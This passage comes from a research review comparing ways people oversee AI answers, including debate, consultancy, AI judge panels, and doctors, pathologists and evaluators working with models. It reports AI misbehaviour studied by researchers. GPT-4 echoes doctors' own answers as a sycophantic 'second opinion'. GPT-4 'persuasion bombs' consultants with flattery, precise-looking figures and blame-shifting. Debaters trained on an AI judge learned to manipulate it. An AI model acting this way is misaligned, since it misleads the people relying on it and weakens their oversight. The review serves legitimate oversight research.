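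People's accuracy rose substantially, from 55% to 71%, but remained reliably below the AI's 75%. They distinguished somewhat between the AI's right and wrong answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's usual answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Participants still correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions where the AI's usual answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the AI argued for the right answer after all. In another 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. Most of the rest were luck or slips. Questioning the AI therefore exposed about a fifth of its errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work badly against an AI that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

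Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for each of the two answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the test did not reliably show that they improved more. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when the AI's usual answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had seen the same pattern with language models as judges, although their judges did worse when the AI was right, which Recchia's participants did not.

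The arguments also made people less willing in general to move toward the AI's answer. This slightly worsened the probabilities they gave, probably because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so confidently agreeing with it was usually right.

### Researching a claim after seeing the AI's answer

The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

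Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4. For example, when a question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts considered only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful.

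Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to give a precise estimate, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but its results give no sign that reading the AI's answer made people more accurate than searching alone.

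Doing their own research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, whose participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who finds support for any claim in the AI's explanation may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere in the explanation. However, the AI may also have failed on questions where online sources would mislead anyone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who saw the AI's wrong answer before doing their research with a larger group who did not.

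If confirmation bias is the cause, hiding the AI's answer may not always prevent it. An evaluator checking whether an AI is safe can guess that it will claim to be. That expectation can influence the verdict before the check begins, which Recchia and colleagues call an "implicit consultancy effect".

### Debates about COVID-19

Judges may also have strong views of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks.

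Judges first said whether a claim was true. They then questioned either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters for three rounds before giving a final answer. The AIs could read and cite relevant sources. There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
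| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points among mainstream judges but raised it by 5 among sceptics. The final accuracy of mainstream judges was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a reliable difference. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive.

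Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of mainstream judges' wrong answers (43% and 42%), but consultancy turned 36% of their right answers into wrong ones, compared with 13% for debate. Having an opponent present protected judges from being talked out of right answers, but did not make them better at recognising their mistakes.

Debate also left judges less overconfident than consultancy did, though they were overconfident after both. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the procedure became 20 points more confident with consultancy and 10 points more confident with debate.

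The number of sessions overstates how much independent evidence the experiment provides, because each of the 68 people judged about 13 claims on average, and one person's judgments tend to resemble one another. The same people also took part in both procedures, so what they learned in one session could have affected how they judged the next.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or funded research into them and concluded that they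 were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, served as consultant and as both debaters. It had no hidden text and relied on its own knowledge.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy group. A change as large as the one in the debate group would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests in the study), but the small decline under consultancy could easily be chance. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, versus 58 to 68.

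The correction and loss rates resemble those of the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

| Experiment | Procedure | Correction rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 35% | 11% |

The science figures come from small groups. In the debate group, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, the numbers were 16 and 18.

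The debate group also started about 10 points lower, so it had more errors to correct. If its members had corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates as the consultancy group, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 47%. The lower starting point therefore explains part of why the debate group gained so much while the consultancy group gained nothing. With so few participants, the gap in final accuracy (57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy) could be due to chance.

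Two more groups answered after reading a debate and before going on to a discussion, so their answers can be used to check the main result. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 people and by 3.8 points among 105, but neither change was reliable on its own. When these groups are combined with the one behind the main result, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, an imbalance very unlikely to arise by chance. The pooled results strengthen the evidence that debate helped, but the estimated gain falls from 16 points to about 10.

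A debate did not fully overcome a mistaken view of the wider subject. Carro and colleagues first asked everyone a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the main debate group, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20% to 44% among people who got the general question wrong, and from 62% to 70% among those who got it right. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judged a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

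Other research is less favourable to debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read a debate and judged which side had accused the real culprit in a story.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate separately into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any arrangement with human judges. Both increases have a corrected p-value of 0.028.

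Most of that 19-point rise comes from the debate. Individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, and a majority vote added about 4 points. Condorcet's theorem predicts almost exactly this gain, since three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 63% of the time.

The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, since weighted voting got 47 of the 72 groups right and ordinary voting got 45. There is still some reason to expect weighting to help, because confident judges were more often right. In an analysis of people who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75.

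Discussion after the debate raised confidence but not accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. In another, each person chatted with two AI models instructed to defend opposite answers. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to humans or AIs.

| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
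|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, human groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Confidence, human groups | 56 | 66 | 71 |
| Accuracy, people in mixed groups | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Confidence, people in mixed groups | 63 | 71 | 76 |

During the discussion, 6 people in the human groups switched to the right answer and 7 switched away from it. In the mixed groups, 9 switched to it and 6 switched away. The 3-point rise in the mixed groups could easily be chance. A modest benefit could go undetected in samples of this size, but the results don't support adding a discussion after people have voted.

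Navajas and colleagues had found that short discussions improved estimates. One likely reason discussion didn't help here is that group members had little private information to contribute, since they had all just read the same arguments and few of them knew the subjects. In the mixed groups, the two AIs mostly continued the debate in shorter form.

### When the judges are AIs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with AI models weaker than the debaters. This also lets them study panels of judges closely. Carro and colleagues, for example, told each AI judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the general subject, so they could control which belief the majority held.

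In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Judges therefore mostly moved toward the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

The next table compares two groups of minority judges. Those with a true general belief gave up the right answer, while those with a false general belief adopted it.

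| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority was corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than wrong minorities accepted a correction. That difference is not reliable after adjusting for multiple tests, so it does not establish that wrong answers were more persuasive than correct ones. The contrast between identical and varied panels is reliable for panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in varied panels of seven, while requiring identical panels of three to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%.

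The varied panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so either could explain the result. The judges' beliefs were also artificial, so a judge that kept a false belief may have been following its instructions. In human groups, one member with the right answer can persuade the rest when the answer is easy to demonstrate, but most of these claims were not easy to demonstrate.

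Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of single AI judges that were not assigned a belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this decline was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma strongly favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side opened the debate and 27.3% when the wrong side did.

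The stronger judges probably had less to learn because they already knew most of the answers. Debate has helped AI judges more consistently when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges were right 69.8% of the time after debates, about as often as people, and 78.5% of the time when they had personas modelled on the human participants.

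An AI judge's weaknesses matter more if developers train the debaters on its verdicts, because the debaters can learn to exploit those weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training on debates improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In another 2026 experiment, by Kenton and others, training with debate led models to game their reward less than standard training with AI feedback did.

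### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In the experiments by Rahman and by Carro, the consultant was wrong half the time. Most people consult an AI that is right much more often and defends the answer it considers correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. Debate might then look good only because it is compared with a weakened alternative.

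The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. Across all judges, accuracy was about 84% after a consultant had argued for the right answer and 37% after one had argued for the wrong answer. If the consultant is right on a share t of claims, judges would be right on

84t + 37(1 − t) percent

of them. Debate left judges right 70% of the time, so consultancy overtakes it once t exceeds about 70%. With a consultant that is right on 90% of claims, judges would reach about 79%. Like the estimates from the quiz, this ignores the extra trust that a mostly reliable consultant would probably earn.

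Defenders of using a consultant AI that is wrong half the time can reply that supervision exists to catch the AI's errors, and that this design gives researchers enough errors to study. Average accuracy on an AI's ordinary answers can hide failure, because a judge who approves everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without catching any errors. An AI's past accuracy also gives little assurance if the AI might deceive its judges on purpose or choose an answer because it is easy to defend.

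This reply is a reason to measure how judges cope with wrong answers, but it does not show that debate works better than open consultancy in practice. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight procedure had outperformed open consultancy. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultants also argued for assigned answers.

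The choice between debate and consultancy also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Take 100 claims from an AI that is right on 90 of them, and suppose that debate leaves judges right 70% of the time whether the AI's claim is true or false. At the rates in the COVID-19 experiment, judges using consultancy would catch about 4 of the 10 false claims and wrongly reject about 14 of the 90 true ones. Judges using debate would catch 7 false claims but wrongly reject 27 true ones. Debate would be preferable despite the extra rejections if an undetected error could do serious harm and someone could easily recheck the rejected claims.

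## Trials and observations of professionals working with AI

Most participants in the experiments so far judged questions outside their own work. Professionals know more about the questions they face, which should help them notice an AI's errors but can also make them slow to accept its corrections.

### Two trials with the same patient cases

In 2024, Goh and colleagues asked doctors to diagnose written patient cases. Some could use GPT-4, and others had only conventional resources such as medical databases and web searches. As Everett and colleagues recount, access to GPT-4 did not significantly raise the doctors' scores. Yet GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked skill and experience in prompting the model.

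Everett and colleagues, who included members of the earlier team, ran a trial to test whether a more structured exchange would work better. They instructed GPT-4 to set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's and to comment on each diagnosis. The 70 doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six of the same cases.

In the "AI second" group, 43 doctors first answered each case using conventional resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the AI's response, and kept or revised their answers. In the "AI first" group, 27 doctors gave the AI the case at the start and wrote their answers after seeing its analysis.

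| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both AI groups scored reliably higher than doctors using conventional resources, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so some of that group's 7-point gain could come from taking a second look. The AI-first group never answered without the AI, so its 10-point gain is measured against the AI-second group's first answers, and nobody knows how well its members would have done alone.

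The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%, but that is a median, while the doctors' scores are means. The AI's mean score was 87%, so the AI-first group scored about 2 points below the AI alone, rather than the 5 points implied by the abstract's figure.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on them, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. These parts account for only 4 of the 19 marks for each case, so this lead adds less than 2 points to the total score. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect an overall difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss one this small.

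In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The rises were also larger, adding 102 marks in total, while the falls removed 13, all but one of which were by a single mark. Cases with full marks for diagnosis and next steps increased from 61 to 88 out of 146. In each group, at least 96% of doctors said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, so a doctor's confidence would have been little help in finding the cases where scores had fallen.

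### How much the discussion contributed

GPT-4 alone scored about as well in the second trial as in the first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the doctors benefited this time because the researchers had tailored the model for collaboration. That may be right, but their trial had no group using GPT-4 without the special instructions, and the two trials differed in other ways. About a third of the doctors in the first trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the second. In the second trial, a member of the team also showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the chat, so they didn't have to work out what to ask.

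In the AI-second group, 14 of 43 doctors sent the AI nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its response. In 10% of that group's cases, the model failed to display the comparison of the two analyses that was supposed to start the discussion. The trial shows that the procedure as a whole helped, but the gains may have come more from well-organised advice than from discussion.

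Some doctors used the conversation to correct the AI. One pointed out that it had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), just below the usual threshold. The AI accepted the correction and explained why the distinction mattered.

Written cases also leave out one of the main ways discussion could help, because the doctor and the model read the same text and neither has a fact the other lacks. In a clinic, the doctor decides what to ask and examine, and may know things that never reach the notes. The model may have an advantage on tidy written cases, since its training data probably contained many like them.

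### A second opinion that had read the first

Doctors in the AI-second group pasted the case into GPT-4 together with their own answers, and its analysis often repeated those answers, although it had been instructed to look at the case first. After a member of the research team noticed this in the transcripts, the researchers compared 29 analyses from each group, covering two of the six cases.

The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of the AI-second analyses (48%) and 1 of the AI-first analyses (3%). Recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often in the AI-second analyses (52% compared with 24%). If the AI would have matched the doctor only once without seeing the doctor's answers, then 13 of the 14 complete diagnostic matches arose because it had seen them. A doctor who took such a match as confirmation would be treating their own opinion as an independent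 second opinion.

The researchers thought of this small check only after seeing the transcripts, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. Still, the difference is large. The AI's behaviour resembles sycophancy, though the doctors had not argued for their answers or asked it to agree.

The AI listed five diagnoses and the doctor only three, so the AI could add two even when it repeated all of the doctor's. That may be why scores still rose when the AI echoed the doctor.

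The echo could also help explain why the AI-first group did better on diagnosis and next steps, since its doctors read an analysis that their own views had not shaped. Everett and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the AI is more persuasive when doctors see its answer before forming their own. In laboratory experiments, people who answered first were likewise less willing to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Anchoring on an AI that averages 87% will tend to raise the score of a doctor who averages 75%, while anchoring on an AI weaker than the doctor would tend to lower it.

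Neither order in the trial kept the doctor's and the AI's judgments independent. A doctor could keep them independent by writing down an answer, giving the AI only the case, and sharing that answer after the AI had replied.

### Pathologists working against the clock

When a diagnosis is given in words, it is hard to measure how far an AI has shifted someone's judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, chose a numerical task from everyday pathology, estimating what percentage of the cells in stained tissue are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

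The 28 participants, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimate and pictures of the cells it had detected. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
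|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers changed to wrong, out of 280 | 19 | 19 |
| Average error in those answers (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The average weight of advice was 0.51, and it was reliably higher under time pressure. The average was 0.39 in the studies of advice that Bailey and colleagues pooled. General practitioners judging cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.54 in an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues mention.

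The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence, because Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and two weeks later the pathologist estimates 20%. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, because the pathologist moved away from the AI's estimate, but this version gives +0.25. A person's estimates of the same image will vary somewhat anyway, and rushed estimates probably vary more, which could account for some of the increase under the countdown.

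A second analysis, which does take direction into account, gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's first estimate a weight of 0.55. The 0.44 could also be too high. When a first estimate is unusually bad, a second one tends to correct it, and a reasonably accurate AI's estimate will lie in the same direction. Some movement toward the AI's estimate would therefore occur even if the pathologists never saw it. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't show how much.

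A weight near one half is ideal for two equally accurate and independent judges, so it is not a mistake in itself. But pathologists should give the AI less weight when it is wrong, and they did so only partly. Even when the AI's estimate was less accurate than their first, their second estimates moved reliably toward it.

Some of those shifts changed the practical conclusion. One common method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Of 560 answers, 29 became right and 38 became wrong when people followed the AI across that line. That difference could easily be chance. The AI made the average estimate more accurate, but there is no sign that it improved these decisions. The answers that became wrong were an average of 24 percentage points from the truth, and further away when time was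 short.

Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. Those with over 15 years in the field were estimated to give its advice about 0.18 less weight than those with under 5. Experience therefore offers some protection against bad advice, but it can also lead people to underuse good advice. Confidence was a less useful safeguard. It rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the AI was present, and people gave the AI more weight on the images where they felt surest of their AI-assisted answer.

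### Written reasons and the screening of new ventures

Pathologists who doubt an estimate can count the cells, but people who screen funding applications have no such check, and they often need to reject most of what they read. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which holds annual competitions for ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of whom the researchers classed as experts, decided which of 48 real entries to a health challenge should go on to the next round.

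Evaluators judged entries with no AI, with only GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these conditions, in random combinations. The researchers point out that the model produces the recommendation and the rationale by the same process of generating plausible text, so the rationale is not a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

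With either form of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Reading a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI when its reason for rejection was a matter of fact, but they followed it 12 percentage points more often when the reason was a matter of opinion. Experts were no harder to persuade than other evaluators. The rationale thus had the most influence on matters of opinion, where evaluators were least able to check it or to tell a sound argument from a merely fluent one.

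The researchers compared these decisions with ratings from a separate panel of experts. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, because nobody can yet say which ventures will succeed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference version of the study from the same year, reports that people with either form of AI help made better decisions than people without it. Adding the rationale made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the study as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale.

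In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, team member Charles Ayoubi reports results for entries that the AI recommended rejecting but the expert panel rated highly. Evaluators overruled the AI on these entries 80% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale. These were only some of the 48 entries, so the exact percentages may depend on a few of them.

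A rationale can make up for this if it also persuades people to accept more of the AI's correct rejections. Suppose that 20 of every 100 rejections the AI recommends are wrong. If a rationale cuts the share of these that people overrule from 80% to 40%, they reject 8 more good entries. The total number of errors stays the same only if people also accept 8 more of the 80 correct rejections, an increase of 10 percentage points. Even then, the outcome may be worse, because a strong entry rejected at this stage is out of the competition, while a weak entry that gets through will face another round of review.

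The team also recorded evaluators' mouse movements. Those who clicked more on the AI's fact-based reasons for rejecting an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. They may have found mistakes by reading more closely, or they may have already disagreed and looked for reasons to support their view.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study what people with expertise in planning nurses' shifts looked at when they received AI suggestions with or without explanations. When an explanation was on the screen, they looked more at it and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. Still, the change in attention suggests how an explanation could stop people from catching errors even when they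 read it carefully.

### Consultants who challenged the model

Unlike the evaluators, consultants at Boston Consulting Group could reply to the AI's rationale in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Randazzo and colleagues. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 of them used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

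Randazzo and colleagues use the term "persuasion bombing" for how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned its recommendations. It tended to repeat the recommendation with more statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, its replies became more varied, with claims about its own reliability, figures that appeared precise and talk of what "we" could achieve. It played down errors it admitted, and in one reply it attributed the confusion to the consultant's failure to provide financial data.

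This is compatible with sycophancy, though it looks like the opposite. GPT-4 kept an agreeable tone while sticking to its answers, so a user could easily take its apologies as a sign that it had reconsidered.

Classifying transcripts can show that a model behaves in a certain way, what forms the behaviour takes and in what order they tend to appear, but not that the challenges caused the escalation. Consultants probably pressed hardest where the analysis looked weakest, and even a polite request to justify a weak analysis may bring a long, defensive reply. A controlled test would start from the same recommendation many times and randomly follow it with either a challenge or a neutral request for more detail.

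The transcripts also don't show whether the persuasion made the final recommendations worse. To determine that, researchers would need each consultant's view before and after the exchange, and an agreed right answer. Downes, a commentator on educational technology, doubts that the case had a right answer, and says that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. If GPT-4's recommendation was sound, answering doubts with further evidence was the right response. However, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model as flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested, which weakens that defence somewhat.

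It is also unclear how common the behaviour was. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, not 72. The 72 may be those who tried to check the model's output, in which case the transcripts come from the people most likely to meet resistance. Downes adds that the model dates from 2023, and later ones may respond differently.

Walsh passes on several recommendations from the research, including checking facts outside the chat, asking the model for neutral replies and having a second AI criticise the first. Checking outside the chat provides evidence that doesn't come from the model being checked, but it is not a complete remedy. The freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues studied checked facts this way and became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

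### Whether people lose the skill to check

Each of these studies covers only one session or a few. Consulting an AI every day may change professionals' own judgment, and therefore their ability to catch the AI's errors.

Some of the evidence is self-reported. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey of people who use generative AI at work. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. One participant, who used AI to save time, said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". A survey like this cannot separate cause from effect. People may think less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought. Thinking less while using an AI also doesn't mean that people are unable to think without it.

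A study at MIT tested ability directly, although its participants were not working in their own profession. According to Cramer's *AI’s impact on cognitive ability*, it examined whether relying on AI to recognise fake news affected how well people could do it alone. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports that the study followed 67 people for four weeks. With AI help, they were 21% more likely to judge an item correctly. When they worked without it in the fourth week, their performance had dropped by 15.3%.

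Fatigue or harder items could also lower scores over four weeks, so the relevant comparison is with people who practise for the same time without AI. Professionals may be less vulnerable than these participants because they have years of practice, or more vulnerable because they would use the AI for years rather than weeks.

The equation for joint accuracy shows why an employer might not notice such a loss. It can be rearranged as

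accuracy after = c + A(1 − c − k)

Each one-point fall in the person's own accuracy (A) therefore lowers joint accuracy by only 1 − c − k points. With a correction rate (c) of 40% and a loss rate (k) of 10%, that is half a point. A professional whose unaided accuracy fell from 75% to 65% would still be right 72.5% of the time with the AI, down from 77.5%. The full 10-point drop would be visible only when the AI was unavailable. In practice, the decline with the AI would probably be somewhat larger, because a less skilled person is also likely to reject fewer of the AI's mistakes.

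Joint accuracy depends more heavily on human skill when the person and the AI judge separately. In the hybrid confirmation tree, if errors are independent and the AI is right 80% of the time, a fall in people's accuracy from 70% to 60% lowers the tree's accuracy from 82.6% to 74.4%, or about 0.8 points for each point of skill lost. The tree is then less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that relies on people as an independent check would therefore need to test them regularly on cases where they cannot see the AI's answer.
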